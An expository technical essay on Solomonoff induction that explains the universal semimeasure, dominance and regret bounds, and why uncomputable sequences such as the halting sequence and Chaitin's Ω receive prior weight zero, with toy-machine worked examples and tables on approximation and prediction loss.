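# Solomonoff induction and uncomputable sequences: does a prior weight of zero harm prediction?

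## How Solomonoff induction turns programs into predictions

Solomonoff induction is a method for predicting how a sequence of symbols will continue. It considers every computer program that could have produced the symbols so far, gives shorter programs more weight, and combines their predictions of the next symbol according to those weights. According to the obituary *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, Ray Solomonoff wanted a completely general theory of inductive reasoning that would repair the shortcomings of an earlier attempt by the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. He published the idea in 1964 in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, which described several versions of the method but proved little about them. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, credits Leonid Levin, a student of the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov, with supplying the exact mathematical framework around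 1970.

No computer can carry out the method exactly, but its advocates treat it as an ideal against which to judge the predictors that people can build.

Some infinite sequences are uncomputable, which means that no program prints them bit by bit without end. Solomonoff induction gives each of these sequences a prior probability of zero, and in ordinary Bayesian reasoning no evidence can raise a probability of zero. Critics call this a blind spot. Defenders reply that a predictor only has to get the next symbol right, and that computable approximations do this well enough even when the full sequence is uncomputable. Judging between these views requires knowing how the method produces a prediction.

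### The task

The data arrive one bit at a time. After each bit, the predictor must give a probability that the next one is 1. It doesn't have to identify the rule behind the data, and the sequence can continue forever.

Let P(x) be the probability that the data begin with the string x, and write x1 for x followed by a 1. Then the probability that a 1 comes next, after x, is P(x1)/P(x). P therefore determines every such prediction, so the only problem left is choosing P.

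If every string of n bits gets the same probability, 2^(−n), which is the obvious neutral choice, then the ratio is always one half, whatever the data. Even after a million zeros, the next bit is still a coin toss. Solomonoff's alternative, as Lang describes it in *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity*, is to draw the code at random and let the history follow from it.

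### Random bits on the input tape

The computer is a monotone machine. It reads input bits from left to right and prints output bits in order, and it can never erase what it has printed. It may print after reading very little, wait for more input, or compute forever without printing anything.

A universal monotone machine can imitate every other monotone machine. In *Universal Semimeasures*, Hay (2007) constructs a simple one by numbering all the monotone machines. If the input starts with i zeros followed by a 1, the universal machine runs machine i on the rest of the input. The 1 marks where this header ends and the input to machine i begins.

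Now toss a fair coin for each input bit. Solomonoff's prior, M(x), is the probability that the output begins with x. To calculate it one adds up the inputs that work, with some care about double counting, since any input that prints x will still do so with extra bits on the end. Solomonoff (2003), in *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction*, therefore counts a program only if dropping its last bit would spoil the result. Call such a program minimal for x. Coin tosses produce a given program p with probability 2^(−length of p), so

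M(x) = the sum of 2^(−length of p) over all minimal programs p whose output begins with x.

The next-bit probability is again a ratio, M(x1)/M(x). A 2008 abstract in Solomonoff's *Abstracts of Selected Publications* describes this as an experiment. The machine is fed random bits until some input happens to give output that matches the data, and then more random bits until it prints one more symbol. The relative frequency of 0 and 1 for that symbol is the prediction.

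### A machine with five programs

A universal machine has infinitely many programs, but an invented machine with five is enough to show the arithmetic. This machine prints nothing until it has read one of the five codes in full. The columns on the right give each program's contribution to M for four strings.

| Code | Output | 0 | 01 | 010 | 0101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 000000… | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
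| 01 | 010101… | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 100 | 001001… | 1/8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 101 | 01, then silence | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | a copy of all further input | 1/8 | 1/16 | 1/32 | 1/64 |
| M | | 7/8 | 7/16 | 9/32 | 17/64 |

To print 01 with the copying program, the input must be 11 followed by 01, which is four bits and so has probability 1/16. Each further bit of output requires another bit of input, which halves the program's contribution.

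Suppose the data so far are 01. The probability that the next bit is 0 is M(010)/M(01) = 9/14, or about 0.64. If that bit is 0, the probability that a 1 follows, continuing the alternating pattern, is M(0101)/M(010) = 17/18, or about 0.94. Observing the 0 eliminates the program that stops producing output and halves the copier's weight, so the alternating program has nearly all the remaining weight.

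After 01, however, the probabilities of the two possible next bits sum to less than one. A 0 has probability 9/14 and a 1 has probability 1/14, and the missing 4/14 belongs to the program that prints 01 and then nothing. A semimeasure is a probability assignment that allows this shortfall, so the probabilities of x0 and x1 may sum to less than the probability of x, but never to more. Solomonoff preferred to rescale the two probabilities to sum to one, which here gives 9/10 and 1/10.

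M is a sum of program weights, and predictions depend on the whole sum, so the common summary "the shortest program decides" is only partly right. Short programs do have an advantage, because every extra bit halves a program's weight. For the string 01, the two-bit alternating program supplies four sevenths of the total. But the string 0 has two shortest programs, 00 and 01, which continue it differently. Many long programs can also together match a short one, as when 1,024 different programs of 20 bits weigh as much as a single program of 10 bits. Lang notes that a hypothesis can gather a lot of weight from exponentially many long descriptions, with no guarantee in advance that a short one exists. Sterkenburg points out that even the weight given by the length of the shortest program for x, in the monotone sense, does not match M(x) to within a constant factor.

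### The same predictor as a mixture of sources

The table allows a second reading. Treat each row as a hypothesis about where the data come from, with a prior weight fixed by the length of its code. The first four hypotheses each print one fixed output. The fifth, the copier, passes coin tosses straight through, so it is the hypothesis that the data are coin tosses. Then M(01) is a weighted average of the probabilities that the five hypotheses give to 01:

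M(01) = 1/4·0 + 1/4·1 + 1/8·0 + 1/8·1 + 1/4·1/4 = 7/16.

A program for a universal machine splits the same way. Its header specifies a machine, and the random bits after the header make that machine's output random. M therefore averages over every semimeasure that some monotone machine can generate from coin tosses.

Sterkenburg sets out the result that monotone machines generate exactly the lower semicomputable semimeasures, and M is one of these. A semimeasure is lower semicomputable if a program can approximate its values from below, with estimates that only rise and that approach the true value, but with no known bound on the remaining error. A program can estimate M(x) by running all inputs side by side, a few steps at a time, and adding 2^(−length) whenever a new minimal program prints x. In the toy machine, the alternating program and the copier might finish early and give 5/16 for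 M(01). If the program with code 101 takes a million steps to print its two bits, the estimate stays at 5/16 until then, with no indication that it will rise by another 1/8.

Levin obtained this odd class by slightly enlarging the class of computable measures, so that a program could list its members. No program can list exactly the computable measures, as Hutter (2007) explains in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*. They would otherwise be preferable, because they lose no probability and a program can calculate their values to any accuracy.

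To write the mixture down one needs a measure of simplicity. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string, K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest self-delimiting program that prints x. A million zeros have a low complexity, while a typical run of a million coin tosses has no description much shorter than itself. The same definition covers a semimeasure ν: K(ν) is the length of the shortest program that specifies how to approximate it. Up to a constant factor in each direction, Hutter gives

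M(x) = the sum of 2^(−K(ν))·ν(x) over all lower semicomputable semimeasures ν.

The constants depend on the choice of universal machine and can be large. Switching from one machine to another changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, whatever the string, but Sterkenburg stresses that for any string fixed in advance, one can choose a machine that makes the difference as large as one likes. The choice of machine therefore matters greatly for short data sets. It does not affect which sequences get the zero weight that concerns the critics, because the priors of any two universal machines stay within a constant factor of each other, so a sequence with zero weight on one machine has zero weight on all of them.

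Next-bit probabilities are harder to approximate than M. A program approximates each one by dividing one rising estimate by another, so its guesses can move up or down. The probabilities are only limit-computable, which means that the guesses eventually settle but the user cannot tell when they have. This is one reason no program can run the predictor exactly.

### Dominance and regret

Most known results about M follow from an inequality that takes two lines to prove. Let ν be any lower semicomputable semimeasure, and let ρ range over all such semimeasures.

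M(x) ≥ c · (the sum of 2^(−K(ρ))·ρ(x) over all ρ)

M(x) ≥ c · 2^(−K(ν)) · ν(x)

The first line is the mixture form, where c is its constant. The second keeps only the sum's term for ν, which gives a lower bound because no term is negative. M(x) therefore never falls below a fixed positive fraction of ν(x), however long x grows. This property is called dominance. Every computable source belongs to the class, so M dominates all of them.

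Predictors without the property are easy to find. Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, compares a machine that only copies its input with a machine that prints zeros whatever it reads. On a string of n zeros, the copier gives probability 2^(−n) and the other machine gives 1. Since 2^(−n) shrinks toward zero as n grows, the copier's probability does not stay above any fixed positive fraction of the other machine's.

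To apply dominance to prediction, we need a way to score predictions. The usual score is log-loss, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the bit that occurred. The loss is close to zero if that probability was close to one, one bit if it was one half, and ten bits if it was 1/1,024. Multiplying the next-bit probabilities along a string gives the probability of the whole string, so the total log-loss of M on x is −log₂ M(x). On the sequence 0101… the toy machine's loss is about 0.19 bits for the first symbol, then 1, then 0.64, then 0.08. The total approaches but never reaches 2 bits, which is the length of the alternating program.

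Regret is one predictor's total log-loss minus that of a rival on the same sequence. Taking logarithms in the dominance inequality gives

regret of M against ν ≤ K(ν) + a constant.

Suppose a rival forecaster takes 10,000 bits to describe. Ignoring the constant, M can do worse than it by at most about 10,000 bits in total over a million predictions, or a hundredth of a bit per prediction. The limit on the total is the same over a billion predictions.

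The derivation assumed nothing about where x came from, so the bound holds for every string, including the opening bits of an uncomputable sequence. Hutter bases his defence of M in uncomputable environments on this bound. But the bound limits only regret, which measures how much worse M does than its rivals in the class. If every rival does badly on some sequence, the bound allows M to do badly too.

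Sterkenburg argues that M predicts well because of dominance, and that its preference for short programs adds little to the explanation. He cites a theorem showing that many other random sources can replace the coin tosses on the input tape and give the same class of predictors, although the simple link between weight and program length is lost. If he is right, the choice of hypotheses matters more than their ranking, and the objection about uncomputable sequences is an objection to that choice.

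### Solomonoff's convergence theorem

Regret compares total losses, but Solomonoff also wanted to know whether the individual probabilities were accurate. He had the idea in 1964 and published the proof in 1978.

Suppose the data come from a computable source μ. At each step, take the difference between the probability that M gives to a 1 and the probability that μ gives to it, and square the difference. Add up these squares over the whole endless sequence. By the theorem, the expected total is less than roughly

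½ · K(μ) · ln 2, or about 0.35·K(μ).

Solomonoff states this for the rescaled version of M, and he credits Peter Gács with the extension to the version that leaks probability.

The proof starts from dominance, which implies that the expected logarithm of μ(x)/M(x) never exceeds K(μ)·ln 2 plus a constant. That expected logarithm is a sum of one contribution per predicted bit, and each contribution is at least twice the expected squared error at that bit. The expected squared errors therefore have a finite sum even over infinitely many bits, so the errors must shrink towards zero.

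For a source with a 1,000-bit description, the expected total squared error is at most about 347. An error of 0.1 adds 0.01 to that total, so the expected number of predictions that miss by 0.1 or more is at most about 34,700, however long the sequence runs. This limit is a small fraction of the predictions only when the data set is much longer than 34,700 symbols.

A computable sequence is a special case in which the source puts all its probability on one outcome. For this case, Hutter gives a bound that involves no averaging. The amounts by which M's probabilities for the correct bits fall short of 1 add up to at most ln 2 times the length in bits of the shortest program for the sequence. If a 100-bit program prints the sequence, M can give the correct bit a probability below 1/2 at most 138 times.

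These bounds limit the total error without determining when errors occur. Hutter shows that after n ones in a row, M gives a zero a probability of about 2^(−K(n)). This probability falls as n grows but jumps up again whenever n has a short description, so M gives a break in the pattern a higher probability after 2^20 ones than after a number of about the same size with no short description. The general theorem also averages over everything the source might produce, so it allows individual sequences on which the predictions never converge, provided that the source gives all of them together a probability of zero.

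### Sequence, source and predictor

The word "computable" applies to three different things in this subject, and arguments about the zero go wrong when they run together.

A sequence is computable if a program can print it forever. A source is computable if a program can calculate its probabilities to any accuracy. A fair coin is a simple computable source, since each string of n bits has probability 2^(−n). Yet the sequence it produces is almost certainly uncomputable. Programs can be listed, so computable sequences can be too, and the coin has zero probability of producing any sequence on that list. M gives the actual sequence a weight of zero, but it still predicts as well as anyone could, because the mixture includes the coin and so, by the convergence theorem, M's predictions converge to one half.

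Conversely, a source can be uncomputable even when every sequence it can produce is simple. For example, a source might print zeros forever with probability θ and ones forever otherwise, where θ is a number whose digits no program can calculate. This source is uncomputable, but its two possible sequences are among the simplest possible.

Whether the predictor is computable is also a separate question from whether the data are. A rule that always gives probability one half is computable whether or not the data are. M is not computable, but it is still a well-defined predictor.

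In the harder cases, no computable source generates the data. An example is the halting sequence, whose nth bit is 1 if the nth program eventually stops and 0 if it runs forever. A source that puts all its probability on this sequence is uncomputable, so the convergence theorem does not apply and only the regret bound still applies.

The weight of an infinite sequence is the limit of M(first n bits) as n grows. In the toy machine, 0101… has weight 1/4, while a sequence that only the copier can print has weight zero, since its share halves with every bit. On a universal machine, a sequence has positive weight if it is computable and zero weight otherwise. Zero weight means that the total log-loss on the sequence grows without limit. The loss can grow by a full bit at every step, or so slowly that the average loss per bit approaches zero. Whether zero weight harms prediction depends on how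 fast the loss grows and on whether any predictor that someone could actually use would lose less.

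## Why an uncomputable sequence gets weight zero

Under Solomonoff's prior M, a sequence has positive weight exactly when some program prints it. It follows immediately from dominance that a sequence printed by a program has positive weight. The converse, that a sequence with positive weight can be printed by a program, is older than Solomonoff induction. Levin, in *Forbidden Information*, credits it to a 1956 paper by Karel de Leeuw, Edward Moore, Claude Shannon and Norman Shapiro, who studied computers with access to random bits. They proved that if such a computer has any positive chance of printing a particular infinite sequence, an ordinary program can print that sequence.

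The weight of a sequence is the limit of M(first n bits) as n grows. M(first n bits) is the probability that random input bits make the universal machine print those n bits, even if it prints nothing afterwards. An input that produces a million correct bits and then nothing more contributes to M for prefixes up to that length, but not for longer ones. In the limit, only inputs that print the entire sequence contribute, so the weight is the probability that random bits make the machine print all of it.

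### The proof

A computable sequence has positive weight. If a 100-bit program prints the sequence, coin tosses produce that program with probability 2^(−100). M gives every prefix of the sequence at least that probability, so the weight is at least 2^(−100). Dominance also implies that the weight is positive, because the source that always produces this sequence is computable and gives each prefix probability 1, so M must give each prefix at least some fixed positive probability.

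Suppose only that a sequence has weight m > 0. The aim is to build a program that prints it.

1. As the prefix gets longer, M(prefix) falls towards m and never goes below it.
2. Choose a fraction r between m/2 and m. Since 2r is greater than m, some prefix p is long enough that M(p) < 2r.
3. Consider all the strings of some greater length that begin with p. Because M is a semimeasure, their probabilities sum to at most M(p). At most one of them can exceed r, since two would sum to more than 2r.
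4. The true continuation does exceed r, because M gives it at least m.
5. A program can therefore find it. The program approximates M from below for every string of that length that begins with p, and waits until one estimate passes r. That string is correct. The program then repeats the search at the next length.

The toy machine with five programs illustrates the search. The sequence 0101… has weight 1/4 on this machine, so we can take r = 0.2. The prefix 01 is too short to serve as p, because M(01) is about 0.44, which exceeds 2r = 0.4. The prefix 010 works, because M(010) is about 0.28. Of its two extensions, 0101 has probability 17/64, or about 0.27, and 0100 has probability 1/64. Only 0101 passes the threshold r, and at every later bit, again only one extension passes.

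Step 5 relies on estimates that never fall. Once an estimate passes r, the true value is also above r, so the program can safely print the string. The program also needs r and p written into it. The proof shows that a suitable program exists but gives no method for finding r and p.

The argument doesn't depend on giving short programs the most weight. It requires only a lower semicomputable semimeasure, meaning one that a program can approximate from below. *Randomness and Semi-measures* (Bienvenu, Hölzl and colleagues, 2013) proves that a sequence is computable if and only if some such semimeasure gives it positive weight. Weighting programs differently therefore doesn't solve the problem, because only a prior that no program can approximate from below could give an uncomputable sequence positive weight.

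### Every finite prefix keeps a positive probability

The zero applies to infinite sequences, and nobody ever observes one. Data arrive as finite strings. The fair coin is one of the sources in the mixture and gives each string of n bits probability 2^(−n), so by dominance

M(x) ≥ c · 2^(−n) for every string x of n bits,

where c is a positive constant that does not depend on x. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, uses the term "open-minded" for probability functions that give every finite string a positive probability. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, point out that this keeps the next-bit probability M(x1)/M(x) well defined, since the denominator is never zero.

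The Bayesian rule that no evidence can raise a probability of zero is therefore less damaging here than it sounds. If a prior gives a finite string probability zero and the string then occurs, the prior yields no further predictions. Sterkenburg, borrowing a phrase from the philosopher Kevin Kelly, says such a predictor would "go into a coma". M, by contrast, has a next prediction whatever the data, and by the inequality above its total log-loss after n bits is at most n plus a constant.

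The probability that the data will forever agree with a particular uncomputable sequence stays at zero. After n bits of agreement, this probability is the sequence's weight, which is zero, divided by M(first n bits), which is positive.

The same split appears in a much older predictor that Hutter discusses, Laplace's rule, which starts from a uniform prior over the unknown chance of an event. After n sunrises and no failures, it gives the next sunrise a probability of (n+1)/(n+2). Laplace took history to be 5,000 years long, or 1,826,213 days, which put the chance that the sun would fail to rise the next day at 1 in 1,826,215. But the rule gives k further sunrises a probability of (n+1)/(n+k+1), which tends to zero as k grows. The hypothesis that the sun will always rise therefore has probability zero both before and after the 5,000 years of sunrises.

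Hutter counts this as a fault because no amount of evidence can then confirm a general law. M avoids the fault for an endless run of ones, which is computable, but not for an uncomputable sequence. How much that matters depends on what the predictor is for. Laplace's rule cannot confirm that the sun will always rise, but it is very good at forecasting tomorrow's sunrise.

### Zero weight and total loss

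M's total log-loss on a string x is −log₂ M(x), so the total on a sequence with positive weight w rises towards a limit of −log₂ w. If the weight is zero, M(first n bits) shrinks towards zero and the total grows without bound. The total therefore stays bounded exactly when the sequence has positive weight, that is, when it is computable.

A predictor's total loss can be unbounded and still be small over any period that matters. Laplace's rule gives n sunrises in a row a probability of 1/(n+1), so its total loss over the 5,000 years is just under 21 bits, even though it gives the infinite sequence of sunrises zero weight. Three invented predictors show the range of possibilities. Each gives the correct bit the stated probability at every step t from the second onwards.

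| Probability of the correct bit at step t | Total loss after a million steps | Weight of the sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 − 1/t² | about 1 bit | 1/2 |
| 1 − 1/t | about 20 bits | 0 |
| 1/2 | about 1,000,000 bits | 0 |

The predictor in the middle row becomes arbitrarily accurate, but the weight is still zero because its shortfalls from certainty, 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on, have an infinite sum. The shortfalls in the top row have a finite sum. Whether the weight is zero depends only on whether this sum is finite, so the weight can be zero both for a predictor that is almost always right and for one that is guessing.

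M's own loss can grow this slowly on an uncomputable sequence. One example has zeros everywhere except at positions 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, which hold the successive bits of the halting sequence. No program can print this sequence, because one could then read the halting sequence from the output. But a computable source can toss a fair coin at the special positions and print zeros elsewhere. The first million positions include 19 special ones, so this source gives the true first million bits a probability of 2^(−19). By dominance, M's total loss on them is at most 19 bits plus a constant. Spacing the special positions further apart makes the loss grow as slowly as one likes.

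### What happens after rescaling

So far, M has meant the original semimeasure, which loses probability when programs stop producing output. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes two interpretations of this loss, as a real chance that the sequence ends or as a defect in the predictor. Neth gives a standard reason for repairing it, which is that people whose probabilities do not add up to one can accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Solomonoff repaired it by rescaling the next-bit probabilities. Other normalisations exist, but *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (2011) gives philosophical and technical reasons for preferring Solomonoff's.

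Leike and Hutter note that the rescaled prior, M_norm, is never smaller than M, so every computable sequence keeps a positive weight. The argument about uncomputable sequences does not carry over to M_norm. Hutter (2003) explains in *On the Existence and Convergence of Computable Universal Priors* that rescaling preserves dominance but not lower semicomputability. M_norm is only limit-computable, so an estimate that has passed r may later fall below r, and step 5 of the proof fails.

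A simple machine shows that this is more than a technical gap. At step t, it prints a 0 with probability 2^(−t−1). Otherwise, it runs the t-th program and prints a 1 if that program halts. If the program runs forever, the machine never prints anything again.

If the t-th program halts, the t-th bit of the halting sequence is 1, and the machine prints it with probability 1 − 2^(−t−1). If the program runs forever, the bit is 0, and the machine prints it with probability only 2^(−t−1). Infinitely many programs run forever, so the halting sequence has weight zero, as the theorem requires.

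Where the t-th program runs forever, the machine has no chance of printing a 1, so rescaling raises the probability of a 0 from 2^(−t−1) to 1. Errors remain possible only where programs halt, and the probabilities of those errors sum to at most 1/2, so the halting sequence has a weight of at least 1/2 after rescaling. Rescaling conditions on the machine printing another bit, and whether it will do so depends on facts about halting that no program can compute.

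This machine is not universal, and M mixes its predictions with those of every other machine, so the example does not show that M_norm gives the halting sequence positive weight. Still, it means that any proof that the weight is zero would have to use some property of M that this machine lacks.

Bienvenu and colleagues cite the general fact that if a measure gives a sequence positive weight, the sequence is computable from the measure. Since M_norm is limit-computable, any sequence with positive weight under it must be limit-computable too, so M_norm gives weight zero to all but countably many sequences. This argument does not rule out positive weight for the halting sequence, which is limit-computable because a program can guess 0 for every entry and change the guess to 1 when the corresponding program halts. Neither Bienvenu and colleagues nor Leike and Hutter settle whether M_norm gives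 positive weight to any uncomputable sequence.

The theorem also holds under a different repair. Leike and Hutter consider a version of M that removes the contributions of programs that print only finitely many bits, then multiplies the result by a constant so that the total is one. Those programs had already dropped out of the limit that defines a sequence's weight, so removing them changes no weight, and multiplying by a constant cannot make a zero weight positive. However, the resulting prior is even harder to approximate. Leike and Hutter prove that it is not limit-computable for some universal machines.

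### Coin flips get zero weight too

Even the correct model usually assigns probability zero to an infinite sequence. For a fair coin, the correct model assigns probability 2^(−n) to any particular sequence of n flips. This tends to zero as n grows, so every infinite sequence has probability zero under that model, just as an uncomputable sequence does under M. Zero probability alone is therefore not a failure of prediction.

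The mixture gives the coin positive weight, and the coin's output is almost certainly uncomputable. M therefore gives the uncomputable sequences a positive probability as a group, although each one has probability zero. In the toy machine, the copying program acts as the coin and has a quarter of the prior. The other four programs either print something computable or stop producing output, so the uncomputable sequences have a combined probability of exactly 1/4. Solomonoff induction therefore allows for any data that a program could generate using random bits, not only computable data.

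Gács (2021), in *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness*, gives an example in which a weight of zero does not harm prediction. The sequence alternates the digits of π with random decimal digits, so it is almost certainly uncomputable and has weight zero. Yet M's probability for the correct digit of π converges to 1, and its probability for each possible random digit converges to one tenth, which is the best any predictor could do.

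The probability of a whole group of sequences can also be zero. In *On empirical meaning of sets of algorithmically random and non-random sequences*, V'yugin (2008) considers a coin that lands heads with probability θ, and the set of all sequences typical of that coin, meaning those that pass every statistical test a program can carry out. He proves that M gives this set positive probability exactly when θ is computable, so for an uncomputable θ the whole set gets zero, as does each member. V'yugin says such a set has no "empirical meaning", because no algorithm, even one that uses randomness, has any chance of producing a member of it.

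Yet a program can draw θ at random, generating its digits as needed, and toss a coin with that bias. The θ it draws is almost certainly uncomputable. M therefore gives positive probability to the hypothesis that the bias is some uncomputable number, but zero to any particular one. Levin similarly distinguishes tasks with many acceptable answers from tasks with only one. Rolling dice can easily produce a long string that no short program prints, since nearly any outcome will do, but has no chance of producing one specific uncomputable sequence in full.

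### Four test cases

Coin flips and a coin with uncomputable bias both involve chance. The halting sequence and Chaitin's number Ω are single sequences fixed by definition.

If a program could print the halting sequence, another program could use it to look up its own entry, then run forever if the entry is 1 and halt if it is 0. The entry would be wrong either way, so no program prints the sequence.

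Chaitin's constant, Ω, is the probability that a program halts if coin tosses supply its bits. Its binary digits form an uncomputable sequence. The first n digits are enough to determine which programs of up to n bits halt. To do this, we run all programs side by side and add 2^(−length) to a running total whenever one halts, until the total reaches the number given by those n digits. No program of n bits or fewer can halt after that, because it would add at least 2^(−n) and push the total past Ω. A program that printed the digits of Ω would therefore let us determine which programs halt, which is impossible.

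The halting sequence and Ω contain much the same information, but Ω holds it in far fewer digits. The first n bits of the halting sequence determine which of n programs halt, while the first n digits of Ω can determine this for as many as 2^n programs. Ω is algorithmically random, which means that no program can compress its first n digits by more than a constant. Its digits also pass every test for fair coin tosses that a program can carry out.

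| Test case | Origin of the bits | Is the source computable? | M's probability for all typical outputs together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flips | A fair coin | Yes | Positive |
| Coin with uncomputable bias | A coin whose chance of heads is one fixed uncomputable number | No | Zero |
| Halting sequence | A definition | No | Zero |
| Ω | A definition | No | Zero |

Each uncomputable sequence in these four cases has weight zero, but M's total loss over n bits ranges from a small multiple of log₂ n on the halting sequence to about n on coin flips and Ω.

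## Uncomputable sequences that computable models approximate well

Defenders of Solomonoff induction argue that M can predict an uncomputable sequence well despite giving it zero weight, because computable models can approximate the sequence with arbitrarily small error. Whether this argument works depends on which of at least four meanings "arbitrarily small error" has. Under the strictest, no uncomputable sequence has such approximations.

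### Four meanings of approximation

In the strictest sense of approximation, a single program accepts any requested accuracy and returns an answer guaranteed to be that accurate. Leshem (2026), in *Universal Individual-Sequence Prediction with a Primitive-Recursive Superpredictor*, defines a computable predictor this way. Given the data so far and a number k, a program must return a fraction within 2^(−k) of the predictor's probability, which can itself be irrational. But any sequence of bits that can be approximated this way is computable. Each bit is 0 or 1, so an answer within 1/4 of the nth bit reveals it, and a program can compute the whole sequence by requesting this accuracy at every position.

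In a looser sense, a program approximates a sequence if its guesses for each bit eventually settle on the correct value, even if nothing indicates when they have settled. The halting sequence and Ω both have approximations of this kind. These are of limited use for prediction, because the guess for the nth bit may still be wrong when the prediction is due. Over the first n bits, M loses only a small multiple of log₂ n bits on the halting sequence but about n bits on Ω, so having such an approximation does not determine how well M predicts a sequence.

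One can also relax the demand by allowing some wrong bits. *Asymptotic Density and Computably Enumerable Sets* (2013) calls a set of numbers coarsely computable if some computable set differs from it only on a set of density zero. For sequences, this means that some computable sequence disagrees with the target on a share of the first n bits that tends to zero as n grows. For example, take the sequence that holds the halting sequence at positions 2, 4, 8 and so on and zeros elsewhere. The all-zero sequence approximates it in this sense. *Asymptotic Density and the Theory of Computability* (2016) also covers approximations with a fixed share of errors, such as 1%. A sequence is coarsely computable at density r if some computable sequence agrees with it on at least a share r of the bits in the long run.

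Finally, a sequence can have a computable model for every error level above zero, one with 1% errors, another with 0.1% and so on, even though no program finds them all. *Asymptotic density and the coarse computability bound* (2015) proves that a sequence can have computable matches at every density below 1 without being coarsely computable. One example uses a construction of the kind described in the 2016 survey. A fair coin is tossed once for each k = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and the nth bit of the sequence is the result of toss k, where 2^k is the largest power of two that divides n. The odd positions then hold toss 0, positions 2, 6, 10 and so on hold toss 1, and positions 4, 12, 20 and so on hold toss 2.

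A program that stores the first ten tosses can be wrong only at positions that are multiples of 1,024, which is less than 0.1% of the bits. Storing ten more tosses reduces this to about one bit in a million. But no program can list a suitable model for every error level. If one did, we could recover any toss from a sufficiently accurate model by taking a majority vote over the positions that hold it. The vote would eventually settle on the right answer, so the tosses would form a limit-computable sequence. Only countably many sequences are limit-computable, and the probability that coin tosses produce one of them is zero.

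| Meaning of "approximation" | Can the target be uncomputable? | What follows for M's average loss per bit |
|---|---|---|
| One program gives any requested accuracy | No | It tends to zero |
| Guesses eventually settle | Yes | Nothing: it can be close to 0 or close to 1 |
| Some computable model exists for every error level | Yes | It tends to zero |
| A computable sequence agrees except on a small fraction of bits | Yes | It has a limit that depends on the fraction |

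These definitions compare sequences bit by bit, which is unsuitable for random data. According to the 2016 survey, computable sequences can match an algorithmically random sequence with a density of at most 1/2. Yet a fair coin is a computable source that gives exactly the right probabilities for a typical run of tosses. It is easier to cover both kinds of data by comparing sources, treating a single sequence as a source that puts all its probability on that sequence.

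### How closely M follows a good model

Let μ be the source of the data, which may be uncomputable, and let ν be any computable model. A forecaster who knows μ has the lowest expected log-loss that anyone can achieve. Call a predictor's expected loss beyond that its excess loss. By the regret bound, M's loss on any string is at most that of ν plus K(ν) plus a constant, C. Subtracting the informed forecaster's loss from both losses and averaging over the data that μ might produce gives

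excess loss of M ≤ excess loss of ν + K(ν) + C.

This derivation does not require μ to be computable or to have any weight in the mixture. Ryabko (2020), in *Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors*, proves the same inequality for mixtures in general, with a constant that is the same whatever produces the data.

Suppose that for every ε > 0 there is a computable model ν whose average excess loss per bit is at most ε in the long run. For a fixed ε and ν, using the mixture M instead of ν adds at most K(ν) + C bits to the total loss. This bound does not grow with n, so the added loss per bit tends to zero, and M's average excess loss is also at most ε in the long run. Since this holds for every ε, M's average excess loss tends to zero. No program can list these models, but this does not affect the result because M already contains all of them.

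M's average excess loss may fall slowly. Suppose one model has a description of 1,000 bits and an excess loss of 0.01 bits per bit, while a better model has a description of a million bits and an excess loss of 0.001. Over the first million bits, the short model guarantees that M's total excess loss is at most about 11,000 bits, while the long one guarantees at most about 1,001,000. The long model gives the better guarantee only after about 111 million bits. If each further improvement requires a vastly longer program, M's average still tends to zero, but perhaps too slowly for anyone to benefit.

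Andrew Barron and Thomas Cover analysed this trade-off for independent observations in their 1991 paper *Minimum Complexity Density Estimation*. For each model, they added its average excess loss to its length divided by the number of observations, and they called the smallest total the index of resolvability. They proved that this index controls the error of a method that selects the model with the shortest combined description of model and data. M averages over models instead of selecting one, but the same index also limits its average excess loss, up to the term C/n.

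### A coin with an uncomputable bias

Suppose a coin gives a 1 with probability θ, where θ is an uncomputable number close to 0.3. No program can calculate the coin's probabilities exactly, but a model that stores a rounded value of θ can approximate them. For a rounding error of δ, the excess loss per toss is approximately δ²/(2θ(1 − θ) ln 2) bits. The table gives the result for a million tosses, ignoring the few bits needed to mark where the stored digits end.

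| Binary digits of θ stored | Cost of the digits | Largest excess loss from rounding | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 bits | about 840 bits | about 845 bits |
| 10 | 10 bits | less than 1 bit | about 11 bits |
| 20 | 20 bits | almost nothing | about 20 bits |

Ten digits are enough for a million tosses because n tosses are too few to distinguish biases much closer together than about 1/√n, which is one in a thousand here. The best number of digits for n tosses is about ½ log₂ n, and the total excess loss is then ½ log₂ n plus a constant. Any fixed number of digits is eventually too few. Over a billion tosses, the ten-digit model could lose about 800 bits to rounding, but by then M also benefits from models with more digits.

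A single short program can replace all these models. After n₁ ones in n tosses, Laplace's rule gives another 1 a probability of (n₁ + 1)/(n + 2). This formula doesn't contain θ, so the rule is computable even when θ is not. Its excess loss on a coin with a bias strictly between 0 and 1 is about ½ log₂ n bits plus a constant, or about 10 bits plus the constant for a million tosses. M's excess loss is at most the sum of the rule's excess loss, the length of a program for the rule, and C.

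The expected sum of squared prediction errors is at most half the excess loss, measured in natural units (nats). This follows from a step in the proof of Solomonoff's convergence theorem that does not require a computable source. An excess loss of 10 bits is about 6.9 nats, so the expected sum is at most about 3.5. Each error of 0.1 or more adds at least 0.01 to the sum, so we should expect no more than about 350 of the million predictions to miss the true probability by that much.

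Hutter's *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* proves a related inequality for wrong guesses by the rescaled version of M, and its proof does not need a computable source either. Suppose a forecaster must guess each bit in advance and guesses "1" with the probability they assign to it. Someone who knows that θ is about 0.3 will be wrong about 420,000 times in a million. A forecaster who uses M will be wrong at most about 2,400 more times, ignoring the constants in both calculations. These constants could be larger than 10 bits, but they do not grow with the data.

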